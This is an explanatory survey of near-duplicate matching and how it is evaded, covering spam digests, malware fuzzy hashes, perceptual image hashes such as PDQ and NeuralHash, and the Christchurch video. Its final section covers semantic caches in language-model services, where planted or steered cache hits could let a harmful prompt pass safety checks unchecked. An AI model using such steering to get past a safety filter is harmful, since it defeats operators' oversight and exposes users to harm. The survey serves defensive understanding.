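With 20 bands of 5, the filter finds nearly all messages with a similarity of 0.8 but also picks up about one in 20 of those at 0.3. With 10 bands of 10, it almost never picks up messages at 0.3 but misses about a third of those at 0.8. Comparing the candidates in full removes many of the false matches from the looser setting, but it can't recover copies that were never selected as candidates.

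### How senders responded

The simplest disguise was to insert a few random characters in each copy of a message. Damiani and colleagues describe these "hash busters", which defeat an exact hash and which readers hardly notice. Senders also encoded the same visible text in different ways. A filter can counter this by decoding the message before it computes the digest.

Filler weakens MinHash more gradually. Suppose two copies share 200 shingles and each also contains 100 shingles of its own filler. Their similarity is 200/400 = 0.5, and with 20 bands of 5 hash values, they match with probability 0.47. The original text is unchanged, but the copies match less often because some of the smallest hash values now come from the filler.

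A sender can also vary the text of each copy by changing names, numbers or individual words. A message of 100 words contains 98 runs of three words, or shingles. Changing ten well-separated words changes 30 of those shingles. The two versions then share 68 of the 128 shingles found in either, a similarity of about 0.53, although 90 of their 100 words are the same. Shorter shingles would reduce this effect, but they would also increase false matches, because unrelated messages share more short phrases than long ones.

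Kong and colleagues note that padding spam with ordinary text can also defeat filters that classify a message by its vocabulary. If people report a padded message, a filter that stores digests of separate passages may then block legitimate messages that contain the same ordinary text.

With *I-Match*, another text digest, ordinary words can disrupt matching more than random characters. I-Match computes one exact hash of the set of words in a message that appear in its list of useful words, called a *lexicon*. It ignores random strings because they are not in the lexicon, but adding or removing one lexicon word completely changes the signature.

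| Digest | What added text disturbs | What scattered changes disturb |
|---|---|---|
| Exact hash | The whole digest, if the filter hashes the part with the addition | The whole digest, if the filter hashes a part that changed |
| Nilsimsa | The balance between the counters | The trigrams around each changed character |
| MinHash | Smallest numbers that the new shingles replace | Every shingle that contains a changed word |
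| I-Match | The set of lexicon words, if the addition contains a new one | The same set, if a lexicon word appears or disappears |

### Replies that use randomness

A sender who can't predict which part of a message a filter will check has to change much more of it to evade the filter. For this reason, the second version of Vipul's Razor could hash a part of the message chosen by a random number that changed over time.

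Damiani and colleagues proposed computing several Nilsimsa digests with different hash functions. The database stores all of them for each spam message, and a mail server picks two at random whenever it checks a new message. In their experiment, filler designed to change one digest had little effect on a second, even when they added more than twice as much filler as they needed to change the first. A sender would have to add enough text to defeat every function, which would make the message noticeably longer. However, the filter has to store and transmit more digests. Damiani and colleagues also considered using a new random function for every check, but then the filter could not compute the stored digests in advance.

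Using several functions doesn't make the underlying comparison more accurate. They all summarise the same trigrams, so legitimate messages that look similar under one function may also look similar under another. Damiani and colleagues did not report false positives separately for this version.

Sarafijanovic and colleagues computed Nilsimsa digests of 60-character samples starting at random positions in each email, and scored two emails by their most similar pair of samples. Filler at the end can't change a sample that contains only the original text, and in their tests copies of the same spam still matched even with 800% random characters added. They did not test synonyms or look-alike characters, which would change the samples.

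At a threshold of 124, where 252 of the 256 bits must agree, the samples produced about as many false matches as whole-message digests did at a threshold of 90. One likely reason is that comparing two emails involves many pairs of samples. A 1,500-character email yields about 32 samples, so two such emails have roughly 1,000 pairs, and a single shared phrase can be enough for a match.

To reduce these errors, Sarafijanovic and colleagues suggested first discarding samples that match known good mail, such as standard formatting or a familiar quotation, so that the samples containing the spammer's own message remain. The same step would be risky with one digest per email, because a spam message padded with innocent text could resemble good mail closely enough for the filter to discard its only digest. The researchers did not measure the effect of this step in their paper.

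Kołcz, Chowdhury and colleagues proposed random lexicons for I-Match in *Improved robustness of signature-based near-replica detection via lexicon randomization* (2004) because a single signature is brittle. The filter makes K extra lexicons, each by removing a fraction p of the original's words at random, and computes a signature with each lexicon. Two messages match if any of their corresponding signatures agree.

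Suppose a sender adds n words from the original lexicon. A given extra lexicon lacks all of them with probability pⁿ, and its signature then stays the same. The probability that at least one extra signature survives is therefore

1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴷ.

With ten extra lexicons that each omit 30% of the words, the probability that at least one of their signatures still matches is 97% after one added word, 61% after two, 24% after three and about 2% after five. The original signature would fail after the first. Random lexicons therefore protect against small changes much better than against a long passage of ordinary text.

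The gain depends on ignoring words, which can also create false matches. If two legitimate messages differ in only a few lexicon words, a lexicon with those words removed gives both the same signature. Each additional lexicon adds another chance of a false match. Designers can reduce the risk by removing fewer words, but then fewer signatures stay the same when a sender changes the message.

### Comparing text after removing variable fields

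On social networks, a spammer may repeat one text with a different link or username each time. In *Hunting for Spammers*, El-Mawass and Alaboodi (2015) studied this on Twitter, mainly in Arabic tweets. They collected 319,390 tweets from seven trending hashtags in Saudi Arabia. In a sample of more than 5,000 tweets from one football hashtag, they classified about three quarters as spam.

To find repeated text, the researchers took up to 200 recent tweets from each account and removed the hashtags, links and mentions of other users. They then computed the *edit distance* between the remaining texts, which is the fewest characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. If two texts were more than 90% similar by this measure, they counted the later one as a duplicate.

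The method catches copies that differ only by an increasing number or a short random word, both of which El-Mawass and Alaboodi observed. Adding a three-letter word and a space takes four edits. This leaves a 60-character text about 94% similar to the original, but a 30-character text only about 88% similar, so the rule no longer counts the shorter text as a duplicate. A complete rewording would also escape detection. El-Mawass and Alaboodi found none in their Arabic data, and suggested that automatic rewriting services for Arabic were not yet available. Language models can now reword text in many languages, so that explanation is out of date.

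Spammers could also hide the repetition by posting harmless automated tweets between the copies, which made the average similarity of an account's tweets nearly useless as a sign of spam. The number of duplicates was a more reliable sign because harmless tweets don't remove the copies, although a very active account could push them out of its latest 200 tweets.

Removing variable fields can also remove the only difference between honest posts. If a broadcaster writes "New episode out now" each week with a new link, its posts would look like duplicates. El-Mawass and Alaboodi limited this risk by using the number of duplicates as one of several signals about an account, so the duplicate rule could not block anyone by itself. They reported false positives for the complete classifier, but did not report them separately for the duplicate rule.

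Edit distance is practical here because the groups are small. Comparing 200 tweets with each other takes 19,900 comparisons, while a million emails would take about 500 billion.

### Digests of files

Security companies use similar digests to recognise altered copies of malicious programs. *ssdeep* divides a file into pieces at points that depend on its contents, then joins short hashes of the pieces into one digest. If someone inserts a few bytes, the pieces further along usually keep their boundaries, so most of the digest stays the same. *TLSH*, which is closer to Nilsimsa, counts small groups of bytes from a sliding window and records which counters are relatively high or low.

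Changes concentrated in one part of a file have little effect on ssdeep matching, but changes spread across the file can affect nearly every piece. Azarafrooz and Brock (2019), in *Fuzzy Hashing as Perturbation-Consistent Adversarial Kernel Embedding*, cite earlier research in which ssdeep always gave a score of zero after more than 70 bytes had changed, which is 0.0014% of a five-million-byte file. They report that another digest, *sdhash*, can recognise a file after random changes to as much as 1.1% of it. However, sdhash digests are 2–3% of the file's length, while ssdeep digests have a fixed size.

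Abuadbba, Lamont and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Malware Fingerprinting through Analysis of Evasive Techniques*, measured how much variation such methods miss in more than four million Windows files submitted to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products. Exact hashes linked 16–18% of the files to others, and TLSH linked 18–21%. The TLSH figure appears to count only identical digests, which would understate how many files TLSH can link when it compares digests by distance. Matching parts of files, such as lists of imported functions and blocks of code, linked 31–41% with one method and 53–59% with another. But most of the links in the higher range came from blocks of padding. In one group of about a million files, 26 padding blocks linked 457,365 files, and 21 of those blocks appeared both in files flagged by at least four antivirus products and in files flagged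 by fewer than four. The study counts these mixed groups as successes, so its false-positive rate of about 1% is a poor guide to how often the method would flag a harmless program. The method compares parts by exact hash, so an attacker could also evade it by altering them slightly, as Abuadbba and colleagues acknowledge.

### Learned models alongside digests

A mail filter can combine digest matches with other evidence. SpamAssassin, a popular open-source filter, scores each message on features such as keywords and links, and Sarafijanovic and colleagues report that it also uses the DCC's database. If a disguised copy doesn't match anything in the database, the filter can still block it on other evidence. An accidental match with legitimate mail also does less harm if it only adds to the score.

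Other filters learn general patterns from the messages that users report. Virus Bulletin's *Collaborative spam filtering with the hashing trick* (2009) describes one that needs no dictionary because it uses a hash function to convert words into a fixed set of numbered features. It can learn from rare misspellings such as "viogra", which a filter with a limited dictionary might ignore. Two words can share a number, but the article argues that this will seldom confuse two important words, because most of the features are irrelevant to spam detection.

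Large mail providers publish few details about the digests they use, which makes some sense because senders can adapt to what they learn. Google hosts the public code for *RETSim*, a neural model that converts text into embeddings for finding near-duplicates. The *RETSim* paper describes MinHash with locality-sensitive hashing as the most common method for this task for more than two decades, and mentions blocking spam campaigns as one application. The public code does not establish that Gmail uses the model.

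## Perceptual hashes in image and video moderation

File digests such as ssdeep work poorly for pictures, because saving a picture in another format rewrites most of its bytes without changing how it looks. Moderation systems instead use *perceptual hashes*, which they compute from the visible picture. Most of these systems are blocklists, like the shared spam filters.

### From a picture to a row of bits

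aHash, one of the simplest perceptual hashes, shrinks a picture to an 8 × 8 grid of grey squares. It writes a 1 for each square brighter than the average and a 0 for each of the others, giving a 64-bit key.

Suppose a filter shrinks a picture to four squares, with brightness 200, 121, 119 and 40. The average is 120, so the hash is 1100, with a 1 for each square brighter than the average. Darkening the whole picture by 20 levels lowers the average too, so the hash stays the same. But if the second square gets two levels darker and the third two levels brighter, the hash becomes 1010. Half of the bits have changed, though few people would see any difference.

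PDQ, a hash that Facebook (now Meta) developed for its own moderation, keeps more of the picture. Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2021), in *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, outline how it works:

1. The program converts the picture to grey and shrinks it to 64 × 64 pixels.
2. It describes the small picture as a sum of wave patterns, from broad changes in brightness to fine detail. This step is the *discrete cosine transform*, which JPEG compression also uses.
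3. It keeps the strengths of 256 broad patterns and discards the fine ones, along with the overall brightness.
4. It writes a 1 for each strength above the median and a 0 for each of the others.

The distance between two pictures is the number of bits, out of 256, in which their hashes differ. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (Dalins, Wilson and Boudry, 2019) recommends a threshold of 30 bits or fewer. The documentation of a later version of the program on pkg.go.dev, a site for Go software, quotes the PDQ specification as saying 31 or fewer. The two rules accept the same pairs in nearly every case, because the median normally splits each hash into 128 ones and 128 zeros, and two such hashes always differ in an even number of bits. Odd distances occur mainly with very poor images.

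PDQ also gives each picture a quality score, and the specification recommends discarding hashes with low scores. In a nearly blank picture, all the strengths are close to the median, so tiny variations determine the bits.

Microsoft released PhotoDNA earlier, in 2009. More than 70 companies use it, according to *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024), but it is harder to study because Microsoft gives the code only to organisations that sign a licence.

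NeuralHash, which Apple announced in 2021, uses a neural network instead of a fixed list of wave patterns. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021) explain in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* that the network turns a picture into a list of 128 numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. Apple trained the network to give similar numbers to a picture and to altered versions of it, such as a crop. Apple then divided the space with 96 planes, and each bit of the hash records which side of one plane the point is on.

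### Chance matches between unrelated pictures

If the bits of two 256-bit hashes were independent coin tosses, the hashes would differ in 128 bits on average, with a standard deviation of √(256 × ½ × ½) = 8. A distance of 31 bits is about 12 standard deviations below that average, and a distance that small has a probability of about one in 10³⁷. A service that compared 4.5 billion pictures a day with a list of 100,000 would practically never get a chance match.

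PDQ looks close to this ideal on average. McKeown and Buchanan (2023), in *Hamming distributions of popular perceptual hashing techniques*, compared about 50 million random pairs from a collection of a million Flickr photographs. The mean distance was 128 bits, with a standard deviation of 8.2. But the closest pair differed in only 10 bits, which coin tosses would produce less than once in 10⁵⁹ pairs.

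That pair was probably two versions of one photograph, since McKeown and Buchanan had removed only files that were identical byte for byte. Jain and colleagues give better evidence about unrelated pictures, because they searched for near-duplicates in their collection and removed them. They compared 500,000 pictures with a list of 100,000 others and estimated the number of false hits for a service checking 4.5 billion pictures a day, as many as WhatsApp users shared in 2017. With a PDQ threshold of 70 bits, their estimate was about a million a day, whereas the coin-toss model predicts fewer than 100.

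The model fails here for the same reason it failed for Nilsimsa digests of email. Pictures are often composed in similar ways. Passport photographs all show a head and shoulders against a plain background, so their broad patterns of light and dark agree far more often than they would by chance. Dalins and colleagues found that some PDQ bits were biased towards 1 or 0 within one type of material, and that much of this bias disappeared when they mixed several types.

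Any element shared by many pictures has the same effect. When McKeown and Buchanan put the same black border around unrelated photographs, the mean distance between them under Blockhash, another 256-bit hash, fell from 126 bits to 84. Under PDQ, it fell only from 128 to about 123.

### Ordinary edits

Most copies of a picture change a little as people save, resize and forward them. Dalins and colleagues tested PDQ on 225,887 images of child abuse from ten finished investigations. After conversion to another format, 99.96% of the images still matched at a threshold of 30, and nearly 95% had exactly the same hash. Shrunken copies also matched well unless they were very small. Adding a large, opaque logo to one corner stopped just over half of the images from matching.

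McKeown and Buchanan altered 250,000 of their Flickr photographs and measured the average share of hash bits that changed. PDQ's threshold of 31 bits corresponds to 12% of the hash.

| Edit | PDQ | NeuralHash |
|---|---|---|
| Lower JPEG quality | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| Enlargement | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| Windows thumbnail | 7.2% | 8.1% |
| Small watermark | 10.3% | 5.5% |
| Cropping | 32.6% | 6.1% |

PDQ's average distance for watermarked pictures is just under the threshold, so many individual pictures are over it. PDQ handles crops badly because each of its wave patterns has a fixed position within the frame, and a crop moves everything in the picture relative to that frame. NeuralHash, which was trained to handle crops, does better.

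The PDQ software can store extra hashes for rotated and mirrored versions of an image. In the police tests, these reduced the distance between a cropped image and its closest match to about 57 bits on average, still almost twice the threshold. Raising the threshold to 60 bits would catch more crops but also flag more innocent images. Each extra hash also lengthens the search. Dalins and colleagues concluded that PDQ works very well on images that nobody has deliberately disguised.

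Video hashes apply the same idea to a sequence of frames. TMK+PDQF, which Facebook released together with PDQ, takes 15 frames a second, computes PDQ-style numbers for each one, and averages them over various stretches of time. It compares short summaries first, and the full hashes only if the summaries are similar enough. In the police tests on 3,366 videos, it recognised copies with a different format, size or picture quality, but did much worse when a title screen had been added at the start. A title adds new frames to the averages and shifts the rest in time. vPDQ, a simpler method described in Meta's public code, counts the similar frames two videos share, so the original frames can still match after others are added.

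### The Christchurch video

On 15 March 2019, a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the killings live on Facebook. The broadcast had fewer than 200 viewers, and nobody reported it until 12 minutes after it ended. By then the video was already spreading, because a user of the message board 8chan had posted a link to a copy.

Facebook removed the original and stored its hash. Sonderby (2019) reported in *Update on New Zealand* that the company removed about 1.5 million copies in the first 24 hours and blocked more than 1.2 million of those during upload. The remaining 300,000 or so were on the site for some time before Facebook found them. The hash list therefore stopped about 80% of the copies that Facebook caught. Its success rate against all copies must have been lower, because the total leaves out any that nobody found.

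Rosen (2019), in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*, attributed the misses to the number of different versions. Facebook found more than 800 that were visually distinct. Pacific Media Watch later quoted Sheryl Sandberg, then the company's second most senior executive, as saying there were 900. Some came from a group that kept editing the video to defeat the matching. Many came from people who filmed a television with a phone or recorded their own screen without meaning to evade the matching, and from websites that recut the footage for their visitors. Rosen explained that official propaganda from groups such as ISIS had been easier to block because news organisations and ordinary users did not pass it on in this way.

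Even so, 1.5 million copies of 800 versions is an average of nearly 1,900 copies per version. Once a reviewer had found one copy of a version, its hash could stop the others, so adding new versions to the list was worthwhile. Facebook shared more than 800 versions with other companies through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body that keeps a common list of hashes.

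Facebook also began to match soundtracks. Filming a screen changes the picture a great deal, but the sound may remain recognisable. Facebook used the audio system, which was still experimental, to find versions that it could not find with visual hashes.

Matching could not have stopped the original broadcast because there was no earlier decision about it. Facebook's classifiers, which evaluate new material directly, did not flag it either. Rosen blamed a lack of similar videos to train them on, and warned that a more sensitive classifier might flag thousands of streams of violent video games and distract the reviewers.

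In May 2019, Facebook announced that a single serious violation would now bar a user from live broadcasting for a set time, such as 30 days (Rosen, 2019, *Protecting Facebook Live From Abuse and Investing in Manipulated Media Research*). It also gave $7.5 million to three American universities for research on detecting edited media and on distinguishing deliberate manipulators from people who unknowingly share an altered copy. In August, it released its photo- and video-matching tools, PDQ and TMK+PDQF, free of charge so that smaller companies could use them and exchange hashes (Davis and Rosen, 2019, *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer*).

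### Deliberate evasion

People re-edited the Christchurch video by trial and error to get it past moderation filters. Two years later, researchers showed that a computer could alter still images to evade such filters almost every time.

Jain and colleagues studied *client-side scanning*, in which a phone checks pictures against a list before a messaging service encrypts them. They tested five hashes, including PDQ and aHash. Their program had "black-box" access, meaning it could obtain the hash of any picture it tried but had no information about how the hash worked. It searched for the smallest change to a listed picture that would move its hash past the matching threshold.

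In ten rounds, Jain and colleagues attacked 1,000 pictures from a list of 100,000, trying three thresholds for each hash. The attack failed only once, on a picture hashed with aHash, so more than 99.9% of the pictures escaped detection. Every altered picture was still recognizable to people. At the loosest PDQ threshold, the researchers counted the change as imperceptible for 73% of the pictures. Evading PDQ generally required more visible changes than evading the other hashes.

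Their PDQ thresholds were 70, 85 and 90 bits, much looser than the recommended 31. This makes the evasion result stronger, because a picture that is more than 70 bits from the original is also more than 31 bits away. But their estimates of false hits do not apply to a service that uses the recommended threshold.

They also worked out why such small changes are enough, at least for a version of the older hash pHash that keeps the strengths of the wave patterns as numbers and doesn't reduce them to bits. Write the alteration as a list of pixel changes δ and the hash as a table of weights A, so that the hash moves by Aδ. The wave patterns are at right angles to each other and have length 1, so

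‖Aδ‖ ≤ ‖δ‖,

where ‖·‖ is ordinary straight-line length. The hash can never move further than the picture does. An evader who wants to exceed a threshold T must therefore change the picture by at least T, which is a real guarantee, of the same kind that Asghar and colleagues later gave for brightness changes.

However, the guarantee offers little protection at usable thresholds. The two lengths are equal when the alteration contains only patterns that the hash keeps, so a change of size T can be enough. On a picture of 32 × 32 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, even the loosest threshold tested, 1.6, allows an average change of only 1.6/32 = 0.05 per pixel, or 5% of the range. The black-box program had no access to this formula, yet 96% of its alterations were within twice the theoretical minimum.

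A service could respond by storing the altered versions too, as Facebook did in 2019. Jain and colleagues tested this by making 50 altered versions of each of 100 pictures. The versions differed from each other by about the matching threshold, so storing one would give little protection against the next. This matters most if every sender makes a new alteration, since a single new entry on the list can still block an altered copy that thousands of people forward.

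Loosening the threshold was no better. For PDQ, they estimated how many innocent pictures a service would flag each day, again out of 4.5 billion.

| PDQ threshold | Innocent pictures flagged per day |
|---|---|
| 70 bits | about 1 million |
| 85 bits | about 130 million |
| 90 bits | about 1.6 billion |

With a threshold of 90 and a list of 500,000 entries, only 23% of the altered pictures evaded the filter. The filter flagged most of the rest by accident, because so many possible hashes were now close to some entry on the list.

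A service might also act only when a user has several matches. Jain and colleagues modelled two users who each send 1,000 pictures. One user's pictures are all innocent, while the other's include 100 banned pictures altered by the program. The two users were about equally likely to reach any number of matches, because the altered pictures matched hardly more often than innocent ones.

Other hashes have similar weaknesses. McKeown and Buchanan report that Hao and colleagues (2021) produced large distances for several common hashes by adding noise to images and by cropping, rotating and scaling them. Struppek and colleagues showed that calculated changes and standard image edits could alter a NeuralHash value. Prokos and colleagues (2023) attacked PhotoDNA and PDQ in *Squint Hard Enough*. According to *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion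 Attacks*, an evaluation of those two hashes found neither robust against attempts to avoid or force a match.

These studies are several years old, and they tested hashes on their own, without the classifiers, user reports and account histories that a service can also use. They show that someone with the hash function and enough skill can get a picture past it. Experiments on ImageNet, a public collection of ordinary photographs, can't show how often people do so in practice.

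Researchers have more recently tried to repair the hashes. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) tests a method called DualShield on eight hashes, including NeuralHash. The method combines small changes that harden a picture before publication with random noise that the defender adds afresh at each check. Because the noise varies, an attacker can't be sure that an alteration that worked once will work again. The hardening is less useful for moderation, because whoever publishes the picture has to cooperate. A news agency might harden its photographs against unlicensed copying, but nobody will harden abuse material.

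The study also checks for chance matches, using 2,000 pairs drawn from 100 images for each hash. That is too few to show that a hash is safe to use on a large service. Even if none of 2,000 independent pairs matched, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.15%. At that rate, a new picture would match about 150 entries on a list of 100,000 by chance.

### Forced matches and tampered lists

An attacker can also make a harmless picture match a banned one. False matches on a spam blocklist mostly annoy the sender, but a false match on a list of child abuse images may send someone's private pictures to a stranger for review or lead to a police report.

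Struppek and colleagues took Apple's network and its dividing planes from a Mac and tested them on 10,000 ordinary photographs from ImageNet. They used the hashes of 20,580 dog pictures as a stand-in for a list of banned material. For each photograph, they chose the closest hash on the list and looked for a small alteration that would match all 96 bits of it. They succeeded with about 91%. Many of the altered pictures had patches of odd colour, sometimes obvious but often hard to notice.

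Matching the nearest of 20,580 hashes is easier than matching one particular hash, so the figure overstates the attacker's success where only a few target hashes are known. Apple's list was also encrypted, but an attacker doesn't need the whole list, since anyone who has a known banned picture can compute its hash. According to Struppek and colleagues, an attacker could send altered pictures that match banned hashes to someone they wanted to incriminate, or spread them widely to swamp the reviewers with false alarms.

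The Colombian police cartoon was on Meta's list by mistake, but someone who controls the list, such as a government or a dishonest employee, could also add an entry on purpose. *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (Hooda, Labunets and colleagues, 2022) examines whether such entries could turn other people's phones into surveillance cameras.

In their example, an attacker wants to watch a room in an art gallery. Visitors take photographs there, and their phones check each one against the list. If the list contains hashes that resemble views of the room, the photographs match and the system sends them for review, where the attacker can see them.

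The attacker has to get these hashes past the people who inspect new entries, and Hooda and colleagues used forced matches to do this. The inspector approves a picture because it really does look illegal, but its hash is close to that of a photograph of the gallery. Inspecting pictures therefore gives no protection unless the inspector can also tell that someone has manipulated the hash.

The researchers tested the idea on PDQ and NeuralHash, using ordinary ImageNet pictures in place of illegal ones and photographs of real places that they took themselves or collected from Instagram. When they tampered with 5% of the list, the surveillance rate, which is roughly the share of photographs of the place that the attacker would obtain, rose above 40%.

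A real list may be much longer than an experimental one. According to Jain and colleagues, GIFCT reported about 250,000 hashes in 2020, and the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) reported 47.2 million. Five per cent would be 12,500 entries on the shorter list and more than two million on the longer one. But the number of entries an attacker needs depends on how varied the photographs of the place are. That number does not have to grow with the list, so the same attack might require only a small percentage of a very long list.

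Hooda and colleagues also found that the better a system recognised altered copies of illegal pictures, the more useful it was for surveillance. Allowing larger differences between matching images makes evasion harder, but it can also help someone who tampers with the list, because a single planted hash then matches photographs taken from more angles and in more kinds of light.

The attack assumes someone who can both submit entries to the list and see the matching pictures, neither of which an outsider could do. Hooda and colleagues do not rule out scanning on phones, but their result suggests that no single organisation should control both the list and the review. Apple's plan partly met this condition by requiring more than one organisation to vouch for each hash.

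### A second hash and a human reviewer

Apple planned to guard against forced matches with a second hash. The phone would use NeuralHash, which outsiders could extract and study. If enough of a user's pictures matched, Apple's servers would compare them again using a different, undisclosed hash. Attackers would be unable to test alterations against the second hash because it would run only on Apple's servers and its results would be hidden.

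How much a second hash helps depends on how the service combines the two results. Suppose that the public hash misses 99.9% of altered banned pictures and matches 90% of crafted harmless ones, much as in the experiments above. Suppose also that the secret hash misses 20% of the altered banned pictures and matches one in 100,000 of the crafted harmless ones (both rates are invented for this example), and that the two hashes' errors are independent.

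| Rule for a match | Altered banned pictures that escape | Crafted harmless pictures that match |
|---|---|---|
| Public hash only | 99.9% | 90% |
| Both hashes must match | 99.9% | 0.001% |
| Either hash may match | 20% | 90% |

Apple planned to require a match on both a public hash and a secret one. This rule almost eliminates forced matches but does nothing against evasion, because a picture that escapes the public hash is never checked against the secret one. After Christchurch, Facebook used soundtracks as well as pictures to find copies, and a match on either was enough. Two hashes alone can't protect a service against both forced matches and evasion, but the service could let either hash flag a picture and leave the decision to a person.

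The hashes must also fail on different pictures. Two hashes that both rely on broad patterns of light and dark may well miss the same altered copy. McKeown and Buchanan cite earlier work in which attacks did not carry over well between hashes with fixed rules and hashes based on neural networks, and they suggest combining one of each kind. The secret hash may also not stay secret, since people can learn something about it from which uploads a service removes.

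A human reviewer can recognise a harmless picture that matched because someone manipulated it, if the service shows the reviewer the picture before acting on the match. But reviewers can't help with pictures that never match, and checking a million false hits a day would take an enormous staff. Reviewing pictures from an encrypted chat also reduces privacy, because a stranger sees them even if they are innocent. In the art-gallery attack, the attacker gets the photographs at the review stage.

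Hash lists are still useful against people who don't disguise what they share. Facebook blocked more than 1.2 million copies of the Christchurch video in a day with matching that a determined editor could defeat. Unaltered copies also repeatedly harm the people who investigate abuse. Dalins and colleagues note that whenever software fails to recognise a known picture, another person has to look at it, which they estimate happens at least hundreds of thousands of times a year in Australian law enforcement. A hash that recognises 99.96% of converted files prevents most of that exposure, even if a skilled evader can easily get past it.

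The case for scanning on phones was weaker, because every user would have lost privacy while skilled offenders could have altered their pictures to evade detection. Jain and colleagues judged that even the best proposals were not ready for use, and Struppek and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about neural hashes. Apple announced its system in August 2021. Hooda and colleagues report that Apple paused the rollout after strong criticism. It abandoned the plan in December 2022.

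## Embedding matches in language-model caches

A *semantic cache* uses embeddings to look up stored answers by the meaning of the prompt. An attacker usually wants to match an entry in a language-model cache because a match reuses an earlier decision to allow, whereas most image filters are blocklists that reject matching inputs.

### How the cache finds an answer

Most of the experiments below use GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache. *When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, for a network security conference in February 2026) describes its two-stage lookup. The cache first finds the five stored prompts whose embeddings are closest to the new prompt's. A slower, more accurate model then scores each of the five against the new prompt, and the cache returns the answer stored with the best-scoring prompt if its score is at least 0.8.

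By default, GPTCache holds 1,000 entries and discards the oldest when full. AWS Bedrock, Microsoft Azure and Alibaba Cloud offer simpler versions that use only the embedding score, without a second model. The stored result may be an ordinary answer, code, a database query, a picture or an action for an agent to take.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Validity*, call a cache hit valid only if the stored answer fully satisfies the new prompt. In their example, two people ask for the tallest mountain in the Alps and the cache has stored a wrong answer, "the Matterhorn", so the hit is invalid even though the prompts match.

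They also argue that embeddings lose information that a cache needs. Let V record whether a hit is valid. Let X contain the stored prompt, the new prompt and the stored answer, and let Z contain only the embeddings of the two prompts. Then

I(V; Z) ≤ I(V; X),

where I(V; Z) measures how much Z reveals about V. However cleverly a cache compares two embeddings, it can't recover information that neither contains.

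The inequality holds for any summary of a text, even one that keeps everything relevant, so it doesn't show how much real embeddings lose. Part of the loss also comes from the definitions, because Z leaves out the answer. No comparison of the two prompts could reveal the Matterhorn error.

### Matching by random planes

Some caches reduce each embedding to a short string of bits, as NeuralHash does for pictures. Each bit records which side of a randomly chosen plane through the origin of the embedding space the embedding falls on. Two prompts match if all their bits agree, which puts them in the same *bucket*.

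The chance of agreement depends only on the angle θ between the two embeddings. Consider the flat surface that contains both of them. A random plane cuts this surface along a line through the origin, and every direction of the line is equally likely. The line separates the embeddings only if it falls within the angle between them, which happens with probability θ/π. One bit therefore agrees with probability 1 − θ/π, and b bits from independent planes all agree with probability

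(1 − θ/π)ᵇ.

| Angle between prompts | Cosine similarity | One bit agrees | All 16 bits agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 0.996 | 97% | 64% |
| 15° | 0.97 | 92% | 25% |
| 37° | 0.80 | 79% | 3% |
| 60° | 0.50 | 67% | 0.15% |

A single 16-bit bucket would miss three quarters of pairs of prompts 15 degrees apart. If the cache used eight independent sets of planes and accepted a match on any one, it would find about 90% of these pairs, but it would also match about 1% of pairs 60 degrees apart.

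Like the earlier figures for locality-sensitive hashing, these percentages are averages over possible draws of the planes. A running cache normally keeps the same planes, so an attacker who finds a collision can reuse it until the system changes the planes or the embedding model.

### Stored answers and stored verdicts

If a harmful prompt falsely matches a stored question about baking bread, a cache of answers returns the bread recipe, which is useless to the attacker. But if the cache stores only the verdicts of safety checks, it returns "safe", and the service sends the harmful prompt to the language model without checking it.

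The danger that a false cache hit lets a new prompt skip safety checks is an inference from how caches work, since the published experiments mostly concern stored answers. It also depends on where a service puts its cache. *vLLM Semantic Router* (2026) describes a system that looks for a cached answer only after its safety checks, so a false hit can return the wrong answer but doesn't let the new prompt skip the checks.

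NVIDIA's *Memory Model Cache* stores the results of safety checks, including those for harmful content and *jailbreaks*, which are attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions. But it requires an exact match after removing spaces and similar characters, so a reworded prompt gets a new check. WSO2's *Guardrails Overview* describes a feature that is a closer example of the danger, because it can allow or block prompts according to how closely they resemble phrases the operator has chosen. The feature need not store earlier verdicts, but if an operator relied on the "allow" setting alone, a false match would let a harmful prompt through, just as a wrongly reused verdict would.

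An attacker can exploit false hits by *planting* a bad entry in the cache so that other people's prompts hit it, or by *steering*, which means writing their own prompt so that it hits a good entry.

| | Cache of answers | Cache of safety verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| **Planting a bad entry** | Other people receive the attacker's answer. | The filter may block other people's acceptable prompts. |
| **Steering onto a good entry** | The attacker receives the answer to a different question. | The attacker's prompt passes without a check. |

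Steering is what evades a filter. The good entry may come from another user, or from a harmless prompt that the attacker sent earlier.

Experiments on planting still provide some evidence about steering. Cosine similarity doesn't depend on order, so two prompts that match when the crafted one arrives first also match when it arrives second. But the hit rate for planted answers doesn't measure how often evasion succeeds. Steering may be easier in one respect, because the crafted prompt can match any entry with a stored "safe" verdict, while a planted entry has to match a particular question. However, a steered prompt must still produce something harmful after it passes the filter, and the language model may refuse it or a separate check may block the output.

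A stored verdict can also be wrong without any attack. Pan and colleagues cite earlier work in which a cache hit became invalid because the conversation had changed, even though the latest messages were similar. For example, "How do I kill it?" is harmless after a question about a frozen computer program, but perhaps not after one about a neighbour's dog. If the cache key covers only the latest message, the message gets the same verdict in both conversations.

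### Planted answers and tool calls

In January 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported experiments in which an ordinary user of a shared cache planted answers for other users. The attacker could send any prompt, see the reply and how long it took, choose which question to target, and use a public embedding model as a stand-in for the hidden one. The attacker could not see the embeddings, the threshold or the internals of the embedding model, and could not edit stored answers.

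The main test used 50 ordinary questions from Natural Questions, a public collection of search queries. For each question, the researchers took a malicious prompt from a set of 4,185 and altered it so that its key would resemble the question's key. They sent the altered prompt first, which put its answer in the cache, then sent the ordinary question and recorded whether it hit the planted entry. GPTCache's threshold was 0.8.

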